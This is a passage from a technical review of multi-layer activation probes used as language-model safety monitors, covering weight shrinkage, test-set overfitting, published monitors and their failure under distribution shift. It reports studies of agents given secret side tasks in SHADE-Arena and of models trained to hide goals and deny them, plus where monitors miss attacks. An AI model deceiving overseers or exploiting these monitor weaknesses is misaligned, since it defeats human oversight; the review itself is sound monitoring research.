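$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma+\alpha T.$$

Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf showed in 2004 how to choose $\alpha$ from the data. If the target $T$ is the identity matrix, the resulting weights rank prompts exactly as ridge weights with $\lambda=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ do. Another target gives every pair of layers the same correlation. It preserves the layers' overall similarity and drops only the details that can't be measured from a small sample. This suits layers better in principle, but it is inaccurate when neighbouring layers are much more alike than distant ones. Shrinkage needs no unsafe examples, so Min and colleagues could use it in their language-model detector with 200 safe prompts.

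**Shrinkage toward equal weights.** The designer can also move the learned weights part of the way to $1/L$ each. Wang and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that Clemen and Winkler proposed in 1986. It starts from a guess at the covariance matrix and treats the guess as if it came from a chosen number of earlier cases. For example, a guess that all layers are alike could count as much as 200 labelled prompts. Its influence fades as labels accumulate. A method that Diebold and Shin published in 2019 first drops some forecasts with the lasso, then shrinks the remaining weights toward equality. Shrinking toward equal weights does the most harm when a few layers are much better than the others.

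An example with two layers is enough to compare these restraints. Suppose the layers have measured separations of 1.5 and 1.2, and the correlation between them is 0.9. These measurements may be right, or both layers may have a true separation of 1.35 and the difference may be chance. If the true separations are equal, a difference at least this large appears in about 13% of samples with ten labelled prompts per class.

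| Rule | Weights, scaled to sum to 1 | Separation if the measurements are right | Separation if both layers are at 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1.56 and −0.56 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| Non-negative, or lasso with λ = 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Ridge with λ = 0.1 | 1.06 and −0.06 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| Ridge with λ = 1 | 0.65 and 0.35 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| Halfway to equal weights | 1.03 and −0.03 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
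| Equal weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The mild restraints lose 0.03 or 0.04 when the measurements are right and gain about 0.1 when they are wrong. Equal weights are the best choice when the measurements are wrong and the worst when they are right. Qian and colleagues propose avoiding the choice by adding the plain average as another candidate alongside the individual forecasts and the learned combinations, then weighting each candidate by its past performance.

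### Choosing layers on the test data

A designer can follow all these steps and still overfit by looking at the test set too often. Suppose someone trains 32 probes properly, measures them all on a test set with 100 prompts per class, and reports the best layer. If every layer's true separation is 1.5 and the correlations between layers are 0.9, the best layer's measured separation will average about 1.59. If the layers were independent, it would average about 1.79. Correlation reduces the overestimate because the layers' test results rise and fall together, which leaves smaller chance differences between them.

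Fitting weights to the test set is much worse than using it to pick a layer. In the earlier table, the apparent separation with 100 prompts per class is 1.94 and the real separation is 1.29, so a monitor that seems to catch 35% of unsafe prompts at a 1% false-positive rate will catch only 15%.

Test data often leaks into a monitor indirectly, through the designer's choices. A designer may try several ways of averaging over tokens, four combining rules and ten penalty strengths, then report the best result. The designer has then used the test prompts to choose the monitor, even without training anything on them. The image detectors that set their layer weights with samples of the anomalies they were later tested on had the same flaw, and so does any "best layer" that a researcher picks after seeing the test results. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, describes the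 general problem that methods that select one model then treat it as the true one, ignore the evidence for the alternatives and so understate the uncertainty.

Nested cross-validation tests the whole procedure, including how it selects layers, without a large extra set of labels. An outer loop holds out one part of the data at a time for testing. On the remaining data, an inner loop makes every choice from scratch, including which layers to read, which rule to use and how strong the penalty is. The selected layers may differ from one outer part to the next, and large differences are a sign that the data can't support a choice among them.

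## Language-model monitors that read several layers

In 2026 three groups published language-model monitors that read several layers at once. One group learned a weight for each layer's score, and another trained a single linear probe on the joined activations of every layer. Both found that using several layers worked better than using fewer. The third group kept the same six layers and varied how the probe read them, so its results show how much the reading method can matter when the number of layers is fixed.

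### Sparse weights on layer scores

The monitor in Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, classifies a prompt before the model answers it. Building and running it takes four steps:

1. Run each training prompt through the model once and record a vector from every layer at the prompt's last token.
2. At each layer, compute the average vector of the safe prompts, the average vector of the harmful ones, and one covariance matrix for both classes.
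3. For a new prompt, measure the Mahalanobis distance to both averages at each layer, and convert the two distances into a probability $p_\ell$ that the prompt is harmful.
4. Add up the layers' probabilities with learned weights and pass the sum through the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$p=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w_\ell\,p_\ell\Big).$$

Step 3 amounts to a linear class-mean probe because the two classes share a covariance matrix. It applies the formula $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ to the entries of one activation instead of to the scores of several layers. Step 4 uses a lasso penalty, so the finished monitor reads only some of the layers.

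Step 4 adds probabilities rather than log-odds, which limits the influence of any single layer, much as the linear pool does. If a layer has a weight of 3, raising its probability from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by about 20, the most that layer's score can change them.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the monitor on WildGuardMix, a labelled collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and tested it on eight sets of prompts, including the WildGuardMix test set. The table gives the average F1 score for the last layer alone and for several layers, using two distance measures.

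| Model | Last layer, plain distance | Several layers, plain distance | Last layer, Mahalanobis | Several layers, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 77.2 | 83.7 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.4 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.6 | 85.7 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

With the Mahalanobis distance, using several layers instead of only the last added between 0.6 and 3.4 points. Switching from the plain distance to Mahalanobis on the last layer alone added between 5.8 and 10.4 points. On three of the four models, extra layers helped more with the plain distance than with Mahalanobis, so part of their benefit there probably came from compensating for a weak classifier at each layer.

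These F1 scores are less impressive than they look, because a monitor can score well on several of the test sets by flagging almost everything. Two of the eight sets contain only harmful prompts. A third, WildJailbreak, has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 safe ones, so a monitor that flagged every prompt would score 95.0. With Llama, the last-layer monitor scores 91.2 on WildJailbreak and the multi-layer monitor 94.7, both slightly lower. Flagging everything would average 70.8 over all eight sets. The comparison doesn't hold the false-positive rate fixed, so a monitor can raise its average by flagging more prompts, even if it gets no better at telling harmful prompts from safe ones.

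ToxicChat is a stricter test because it consists of real chatbot queries, 87% of which are safe. Using several layers raised the F1 score by 9.4 points with Mistral, 4.3 with Llama and 1.9 with OLMo, but lowered it by 3.1 with Qwen. The gains on the first three models therefore don't come only from flagging more queries.

The full monitor falsely flagged about 1% of the prompts in seven harmless benchmarks. Most prompts in these benchmarks are exam questions, maths problems or coding tasks, which are easy to recognise as safe. The Llama version flagged nearly 4% of the prompts in Alpaca, a set of general instructions closer to what users ask a chatbot.

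### Which layers the lasso kept

The last layer is a convenient baseline but often a poor one, since intermediate layers tend to carry more usable information. Some of the gain could come simply from not relying on the last layer, and a monitor that reads one well-chosen middle layer would get that part too. The learned weights allow a rough check. If this were the main explanation, the gain should be large where the largest weights are on middle layers and small where they are on late ones. Mistral and OLMo fit this pattern. Mistral's largest weights are on middle layers and it gained 3.4 points, while OLMo's are on the final layers and it gained 0.7. Qwen does not fit, since its largest weights are also on middle layers but it gained only 0.6.

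Chrabąszcz and colleagues also varied the strength of the lasso penalty. A sparse subset of layers consistently performed better than either a single layer or all of them. Strong correlation between layers would produce this pattern, because each layer after the first few adds little new evidence but one more weight to estimate. However, the single layer in this comparison is presumably the one that survives the strongest penalty, which may not be the best single layer. The researchers also measured performance on the eight test sets, so choosing the penalty from those results would mean tuning the monitor on its test data.

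A related problem is that the researchers fitted the layer weights on the whole training set, which also supplied the class averages and covariances, instead of on out-of-fold scores. This leak doesn't inflate the test results, but it may have made the monitor worse, especially with few labels. On Llama, the F1 score was 82.7 with 100 training prompts, 86.2 with 1,000 and 88.1 with the full set.

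The paper also reports that the monitor beats earlier probes, but the margins are hard to rely on because three of its tables give different averages (82.1, 84.5 and 86.0) for one rival method on the same Llama model.

### One linear probe on every layer

Anthropic's monitor for weapons-related requests joins the layers before any scoring takes place. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained it on Claude Sonnet 4. At every token $t$ of the conversation, the probe takes the activations from all layers as one long vector $\psi_t$ and computes a single linear score,

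$$s_t=\theta^\top\psi_t+b.$$

The monitor has to score the answer as the model writes it, so a high score on a single token shouldn't be enough to stop the answer. During training, the researchers average the score over 16 consecutive tokens, giving $\bar s_t$. In use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight serves the same purpose and requires storing only one number.

The labels create a further difficulty, because they describe whole conversations. An exchange labelled harmful may begin with a hundred harmless tokens, and ordinary training would push the probe to call those harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's penalty by

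$$a_t=\frac{e^{\bar s_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar s_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores. In a harmful exchange, most of the weight falls on the tokens where the probe already sees the most harm, so it can score the innocent opening as innocent. In a safe exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the worst false alarms. Removing both the averaging and the weighting gave the worst of the versions in this test, so these choices matter along with the choice of layers.

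To compare selections of layers, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of the model. They set each version's threshold so that the monitor would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded when the monitor used all layers, and more succeeded with every smaller selection of layers. This is stronger evidence than a difference in F1, because all the versions had the same false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.

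However, a probe on fewer layers also has fewer weights, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the extra layers from the benefit of the extra weights. In one of the paper's examples, an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per activation, an all-layer probe has 188,416 weights and a one-layer probe has 4,096. A small neural network on one layer, with as many weights as the all-layer probe, would have been a useful control. A plain average of separate layer scores would have been another, because the experiment varies only how many layers are joined and doesn't test whether joining them is the best way to use them.

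The probe had plenty of training data, since it used about a quarter of the available exchanges and training on more didn't improve it. Wu and Wei's all-layer probe outperformed their single-layer probe only when it had thousands of labels, so a developer with a few hundred examples shouldn't expect the same result.

### Adding a classifier whose errors differ

Cunningham and colleagues then combined the all-layer probe with a separate language-model classifier that reads the same conversation as text. They used two such classifiers, a small one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of its size. On its own, the probe did better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

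Each combination was a weighted average of two log-odds, $\alpha s_1+(1-\alpha)s_2$. Combining the two text classifiers was modestly better than using either alone. The best result came from combining the probe with the small classifier, which gave a large improvement over either alone even though the probe adds almost no computation.

The researchers attribute this to differences in how the scores correlate. Across the attempts to obtain weapons information, the probe's scores were less correlated with the small classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Because these cases are all attacks, the correlations are closer to within-class correlations than ones from a mixed test set would be. They don't cover false alarms, which depend on how the scores correlate among safe conversations.

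The formula for two equally good detectors shows how much this can matter. Suppose each has a separation of 3 and the threshold allows 0.1% false positives.

| Correlation between the two detectors | Separation after averaging | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 3.00 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 3.08 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 65% |

These correlations are illustrations, not Anthropic's measurements. A separate classifier is more likely than another layer to make different mistakes because it processes the conversation with different weights. Something that misleads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 may not mislead the classifier. The two detectors still aren't fully independent, because they learned from the same conversations. The probe's training labels also came from another classifier of the same family, although labels from the original data pipeline worked about equally well.

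Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight $\alpha$ for each pair of detectors on the test set. For the probe and the small classifier, this probably inflated the results only slightly, because only one number was chosen and $\alpha=0.5$ was already close to the best value. The production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. The probe reads all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it. The system runs the classifier and combines the scores only for that share, which avoids most of the classifier's computation. In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

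### Weights that change with the input

Lasso weights and a linear probe on joined layers share a limitation, which is that a layer has the same influence on every prompt. This is awkward if different dangers show up at different depths, as Min and colleagues found for jailbreaks, planted instructions and backdoors. Attention removes the limitation by computing the weights from the activations themselves:

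$$S=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}a_\ell(h_1,\dots,h_L)\;v_\ell(h_\ell).$$

Here $v_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ contributes, and the weights $a_\ell$ are positive, sum to 1 and vary by prompt. A monitor could rely on layer 10 to detect a jailbreak and on layer 25 to detect a backdoor, if its training data contained both.

In 2025, Malavika Suresh and colleagues applied this idea to language models to detect hallucinations (statements that a model makes up). They called the method cross-layer attention probing. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a transformer encoder, the type of network that language models are built from, running across the layers at a single token. The encoder treats the layers as a short sequence, as a language model treats a sentence.

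A monitor that reads many tokens as well as several layers can combine either the tokens or the layers first. A two-stage aggregator first summarises the tokens within each layer and then combines the $L$ summaries. This takes little compute, because the second stage handles only one vector per layer, but a simple summary, such as an average, doesn't preserve whether two layers responded to the same token. Suppose a feature at layer 10 and a feature at layer 20 each equal 1 at one of ten tokens and 0 at the others. Both average 0.1, whether they respond to the same token or to different ones. A monitor that joins the layers at each token first can distinguish these cases, because the covariance between the two features across the tokens is 0.09 when they respond to the same token and −0.01 when they don't.

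### Averaging compared with joint reading

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared both approaches. They assembled FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the assistant states something the conversation shows to be false. They then trained four kinds of probe on it, all using the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

- **Averaged linear probes.** Each layer has its own linear probe on the last token, and the monitor averages the six probabilities with equal weights.
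- **Averaged small networks.** The arrangement is the same, but each layer has a neural network with 256 hidden units in place of the linear probe.
- **The covariance probe.** At each token it joins the six layers and compresses them to 64 numbers, $g_t$. A final linear step reads their average over the tokens and features computed from their covariance,

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}(g_t-\bar g)(g_t-\bar g)^\top.$$

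- **The axial probe.** This is a small transformer with four blocks, each of which attends first across tokens and then across layers. Alternating the two is much cheaper than attending over every combination. With 1,000 tokens and six layers, it takes about a sixth of the comparisons.

The covariance probe multiplies features from different layers, and the axial probe can do something similar. Both can therefore learn rules like "unsafe if exactly one of these two features is present", which no weighted sum of linear layer scores can express.

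The main test used SHADE-Arena, an environment in which an AI agent works on an ordinary task and, in half the runs, also has secret instructions to do something the user didn't ask for. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer for the agent, once as "No." and once as "Yes." The monitor's score was the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers. The covariance and axial probes read more tokens than the other two probes, but only those of the question and the answer, so any information they used about the agent's earlier actions had to reach those tokens through the agent's attention.

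On most of the larger models, the AUROCs of the four designs lay within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3.

| Probe on Kimi K3 | Tokens | How it combines layers | Trainable weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear | last | equal average | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| Averaged small networks | last | equal average | 11,013,126 | 0.94 |
| Covariance | question and answer | concatenation | 5,538,177 | 0.98 |
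| Axial | question and answer | attention | 8,134,401 | 0.98 |

The probes differ much more at a fixed false-positive rate. The next table shows the share of steps that each probe flags from a run's first secret-task step onwards, when it flags 1% of the other steps.

| Agent | Averaged linear | Averaged small networks | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7% | 23.2% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
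| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1% | 28.6% | 32.9% | 38.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 39.2% | 29.1% | 29.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4% | 30.5% | 64.5% | 61.2% |

On Kimi K3, the covariance probe catches four times as many steps as the average of linear probes. On Nemotron-3 Ultra the order reverses, and the plain average, with 49,158 weights, beats designs with more than six million. Across the nine models studied, the covariance probe catches the most on five, the axial probe on two, and each of the averaged designs on one. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the covariance or axial probe. That is a reasonable default, but a developer can't assume that either will be the best on a particular model.

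Results on data like the training set would not have predicted the reversal. When the probes read Nemotron-3 Ultra's activations on held-out FIBS transcripts, the covariance and axial designs had AUROCs of about 0.998, while the six separate linear probes averaged 0.969.

### Layers, tokens and capacity

All four probes read the same six layers, so the agent tests don't measure what the extra layers add, but they partly separate the other causes of improvement. Replacing the linear probes with small networks changes only the capacity at each layer, and it raises the detection rate on Kimi K3 from 16.4% to 30.5%. The covariance probe reaches 64.5% with half as many weights as the averaged networks, so its size can't explain the further gain. That gain must come from reading more tokens, reading the layers jointly, or some other difference between the designs. The experiment changes the first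 two together, and a covariance probe on a single layer would have separated them.

Training may also have favoured the more elaborate probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on one Qwen model and used them everywhere. The settings suited most of the other combinations they checked, but not the small networks on Kimi K3, which reached a held-out AUROC of 0.917 with these settings and 0.946 with the best ones for that model. The linear probes' error was still falling at the highest learning rate they tried, so better training might have narrowed the gap. Increasing the number of training transcripts from 39,000 to 152,980 raised the AUROC of the averaged networks on Kimi K3 by 0.175, but that of the covariance probe by only 0.002.

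A second set of experiments comes closer to a single-layer comparison. It uses models that the group and other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having one. On seven of these models, a linear probe that read one layer at the last token of the denial reached a median AUROC between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on which of the four deeper layers it read. The axial probe reached 0.94, which is 0.08 higher than the best of these layers. Reading several layers could have added at most that 0.08, and only if reading more tokens and having more capacity added nothing.

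A related test on eight such models suggests that these other factors did contribute. The researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" before reading the activations. The median AUROCs were then 0.90 for the averaged linear probes, 0.89 for the averaged networks, 0.90 for the covariance probe and 0.91 for the axial probe. One likely explanation is that the question makes the model gather the relevant evidence at the last token, so a probe that reads only that token loses little. The two tests also differ in whether the probe can see the model's written reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question either. A baseline that uses only the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, without reading any activations, did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.91.

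### What else changes with the number of layers

In each of these comparisons, something besides the number of layers differs between the simpler monitor and the more elaborate one.

| Comparison | Simpler monitor | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | last layer | false-positive rate, learned weights |
| Cunningham and colleagues | fewer layers | number of probe weights |
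| Hollinsworth and colleagues, agents | average of six layers | tokens, probe size; number of layers is equal |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goals | one of four deeper layers | tokens, probe size |
| Wu and Wei | one layer | tokens, probe size |

The choice of baseline can account for most of a reported gain. Suppose a model's last layer has a separation of 1.2, its best layer has 1.5, and averaging many good layers gives 1.58, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9. The AUROC is then 0.80 for the last layer, 0.86 for the best layer, and 0.87 for the average. Most of the rise comes from choosing a better layer, and combining layers adds only 0.01. If the last layer were the baseline, the whole rise would appear to come from the multi-layer design.

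All three groups had at least tens of thousands of labelled examples or could generate more. Most of each group's unsafe examples were artificial, either written for a benchmark, produced by a language model or collected from people paid to attack the system. With so much data, a flexible probe can more easily learn quirks of the dataset, and a test set from similar sources won't reveal this.

A researcher could run a cleaner experiment with existing technology by storing the activations of every layer for one labelled dataset, having every probe read the same tokens, and comparing five monitors at the same false-positive rate: the best single layer on validation data, an equal average, a sparse weighted sum, a probe on all layers, and a probe on all layers compressed to the size of one layer. Repeating the comparison with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels would show roughly how many labels are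 needed before the extra weights improve detection. The researcher could also use the stored scores to calculate the within-class correlations that the published studies leave out.

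## What distribution shift does to a fused score

A designer fits the layer weights on one collection of prompts, but the monitor then scores different ones. Users write in new languages, paste in longer documents and ask about subjects that the collection didn't cover. How much this distribution shift damages the fused score depends on the layer weights and on how the shift changes each layer's scores.

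### Four kinds of change

Suppose the designer scaled the layer scores so that safe prompts had a mean of 0, chose weights $w$, and set a threshold $t$. In the new data, safe prompts have mean scores $b$, the separations are $\delta'$ and the covariance matrix is $\Sigma'$. If the scores are still normally distributed, the false-positive rate and the fused separation become

$$P_F=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-w^\top b}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma' w}}\right),\qquad \delta_S'=\frac{w^\top\delta'}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma' w}}.$$

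The offset $b$ appears only in the first formula. If every prompt's score at a layer rises by the same amount, the monitor still ranks prompts in the same order, but the old threshold flags too many of them. If the offset affects only some prompts, the ranking can get worse too. For example, if long prompts gain half a point and short ones don't, a safe long prompt can score higher than an unsafe short one.

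A smaller separation worsens the ranking, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. A change in correlation changes the spread of the fused score. Because the spread appears in both formulas, this affects both the ranking and the false-positive rate.

The share of unsafe prompts appears in neither formula, but it affects what fraction of flags are correct. If a monitor catches 22% of unsafe prompts and flags 1% of safe ones, about 18% of its flags are correct when one prompt in 100 is unsafe, but only about 2% are correct when one in 1,000 is unsafe.

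### The two-layer monitor after a shift

The two layers with separations of 1.5 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.9 had best weights of 2.21 and −0.79. The table compares these learned weights with equal weights after various changes. The threshold for each set of weights allowed 1% false positives on the old data.

| Change in the new data | Separation, learned weights | Separation, equal weights | False positives, learned weights | False positives, equal weights |
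|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 1.39 | 1% | 1% |
| All layer 1 scores rise by 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| All scores at both layers rise by 0.5 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Layer 1's separation falls to 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.08 | 1% | 1% |
| Layer 2's separation falls to 0.6 | 1.85 | 1.08 | 1% | 1% |
| The correlation falls to 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.56 | 3.3% | 0.4% |

When layer 1 loses much of its signal, the learned weights do worse than layer 1 alone, which still has a separation of 0.9. They still subtract layer 2, although it is now the better detector. If layer 2 loses signal instead, the learned weights do better because there is less to subtract. If both layers lose the same fraction of their separation, so do both rules, and the learned weights stay ahead.

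Offsets follow a similar pattern. An offset in layer 1 alone is multiplied by that layer's weight of 2.21, and nothing cancels it. When both layers rise together, the other layer's negative weight removes part of the increase, and the learned weights do slightly better than equal ones. If only the safe prompts rise at layer 1, the ranking also gets worse, and the separation falls to 0.82 with learned weights and 1.13 with equal ones.

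Larger weights with opposite signs are much more fragile. With a correlation of 0.99, the best weights for these two layers were 15.68 and −14.32, which gave a separation of 2.52. If the correlation drops only to 0.95, the separation with those weights falls to 1.28 and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to nearly 12%. With equal weights, the separation barely changes, from 1.35 to 1.37.

Averaging many layers protects well against a fault in one of them. With 32 layers at a correlation of 0.9, an offset of 0.5 in a single layer raises the false-positive rate of the plain average from 1% to 1.04%. If all 32 layers rise by 0.5, the rate reaches 3.6%. How much combining layers helps under distribution shift therefore depends on whether real shifts affect layers separately or together.

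### Longer inputs and new datasets

Some shifts cause errors because of how a probe handles tokens, and these probably affect every layer at once. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, while the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long prompts. An attack of 1,000 tokens makes up about a thousandth of such a long prompt, so it hardly changes the average.

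Taking the highest token score instead of the average can cause the reverse problem. One probe that did this missed none of the long attacks, but it flagged 82% of the long safe prompts, compared with 1.1% of short ones. A longer prompt tends to have a higher maximum simply because it has more tokens. If token scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 1,000 would average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million would average 4.9.

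If the probes at every layer pool tokens in the same way, their scores will all drift in the same direction on long prompts. Merging the scores won't correct this error, but a better pooling method can. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, to design a probe, which they trained only on short prompts. It missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long safe prompts.

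Probes can do worse on data from new sources even when the prompts are of ordinary length. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, planted instructions, harmful requests and harmless text. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from all datasets in both training and testing. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. The drop was similar for Gemma-3-27B and about twice as large for two small Qwen models.

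Accuracy probably falls on held-out datasets because a probe can learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so recognising the style of an email archive is enough to label all its emails correctly. A classifier using one layer's activations identified which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. The datasets with only one label don't explain the whole gap, since accuracy on five datasets with a real mixture of safe and unsafe prompts still fell by 12.5 points when they were held out.

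Holding out a dataset can still be too lenient a test if the training data includes a similar one. AdvBench and HarmBench are both lists of direct harmful requests. Fomin's probe classified 71% of these requests correctly when one of the two datasets was missing from training, but only 45% when both were.

Full language-model classifiers have the same weakness. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained such classifiers on a restricted set of unsafe conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of the training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, a classifier built on Gemma 2 9B caught 91% of unsafe conversations like those in training and an average of 31% of conversations across the new kinds. It caught 83% of replies in which the assistant tried to control the user, but none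 of the answers containing insecure code.

Shift doesn't always do this much harm. Dong and colleagues trained probes to detect planted instructions, and the probes kept an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 when the attacks, the agent's instructions and the tasks were all new. The researchers picked the layer using the test results, so these figures are slightly optimistic, but a probe on Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on two separate benchmarks. The gap between training and unseen settings shrank as the training set grew. Detecting planted instructions is easier than detecting harm in general, because every attack has the same basic form, an instruction placed where data should be.

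### The most informative layers move

Distribution shift weakens some layers more than others, which can change the best weights for combining them. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which concerns probes that estimate a model's uncertainty, reports that most layers do about equally well on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, early and final layers get much worse while middle layers hold up better, and the difference grows with the size of the shift. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds the same weakness in the last layers of image models and attributes it to differences between the pretraining data and the task data.

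Middle layers are therefore a sensible default, but Fomin's results include a clear exception. The table shows the accuracy of probes on different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, tested on five held-out datasets. The layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

| Held-out dataset | Layer 19 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA (instructions planted in emails, code and tables) | 7% | 14% | 60% | 63% |
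| LLMail (instructions planted in emails) | 58% | 72% | 84% | 71% |
| InjecAgent (instructions planted in tool results) | 89% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 63% | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| HarmBench (direct harmful requests) | 46% | 45% | 45% | 43% |

On BIPIA, moving from layer 25 to layer 27 raises accuracy from 14% to 60%, while on HarmBench the choice of layer hardly matters. Nearly all the prompts in these five datasets are attacks, so accuracy is essentially the detection rate at a fixed threshold. A low rate could mean that the layer has lost the signal or that an offset has pushed its scores below the threshold. Fomin also reports that the best threshold varies widely between held-out datasets, so offsets probably explain part of the differences.

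The same uncertainty affects whole sets of layers. In image models, Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that the best combinations of layers were similar for different anomalies when the normal images came from the same dataset, but quite different when the normal images came from another dataset.

The best layer can also move when a developer replaces the model with a larger one from the same family. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used class-mean probes to distinguish descriptions of tests from descriptions of real use. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best layer was 96% to 97% of the way through the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 56% through the 7-billion model, and 2% to 3% through the two largest. The best layer also moved from late to earlier in Gemma 2, but it stayed in the middle in Llama 3.2.

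This evidence is weaker than the size of the movement suggests. The largest Gemma model's best layer had an AUROC of only 0.586, and with 200 examples of each kind, the sampling error is about 0.03. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best reading comes from the input to the first layer, where activations are still plain token vectors. Averaged over a text, these vectors can show only which tokens it contains. Differences in vocabulary therefore explain this peak more simply than Manek's suggestion that larger models may represent the distinction earlier and more abstractly. Under either explanation, a developer can't copy layer weights from one model to its successor.

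### Stacked layers on unseen benchmarks

The most direct test of fused scores under shift comes from Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*. They studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts. Every monitor read only the last token of the prompt. The main comparison involves three of them:

- **Best single layer.** A logistic-regression probe on the layer that did best on validation data.
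- **Stacked linear scores.** The same kind of probe at every layer, with a second logistic regression to weight the scores.
- **Stacked class-mean scores.** The same second stage, with a class-mean probe at every layer.

The stacked linear scores and the best single layer differ only in whether they use all layers with learned weights or just one, so comparing them is cleaner than the comparisons in the previous section. When the training data included all seven benchmarks, the average AUROC on new prompts was 0.954 for the stacked linear scores, 0.941 for the best single layer and 0.911 for the stacked class-mean scores. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught 39%, 34% and 28% of unsafe prompts, respectively.

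If the scores follow bell curves, the best layer's AUROC of 0.941 corresponds to a separation of 2.21 standard deviations between the classes, and the stacked layers' AUROC of 0.954 corresponds to 2.38. Under that assumption, the stacked layers provide as much evidence as 1.16 independent copies of the best layer, close to what a within-class correlation of 0.9 between layers would give.

Sim and Park then held out one benchmark at a time, trained on the other six, and tested on the held-out one. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine models.

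| Held-out benchmark | Best single layer | Stacked linear scores | Stacked class-mean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.733 |
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.799 | 0.877 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.937 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.965 | 0.920 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.933 | 0.868 |
| Average | 0.842 | 0.889 | 0.889 |

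The stacked linear scores beat the best single layer on every held-out benchmark, and their average lead grew from 0.013 to 0.047. This is good evidence that combining layers helps more under shift than on familiar data, probably because the best layer on six benchmarks is often a poor choice for the seventh, and a combination depends less on any one layer.

The two stacked methods have the same average, but using class means works much better on ToxicChat and JBB-Behaviors, while using learned boundaries works much better on DoNotAnswer and WildJailbreak. A developer who knows only that new data will differ from the training data has little basis for choosing between them.

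These averages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The first test ranks prompts from all seven benchmarks together, so a method can score higher by recognising prompts from a mostly unsafe benchmark. The second test ranks prompts only within one benchmark, so part of the fall from 0.954 to 0.889 may come from the change in test. Both tests compare the methods fairly, but AUROC doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount, so neither test measures how such a shift affects decisions made at a fixed threshold.

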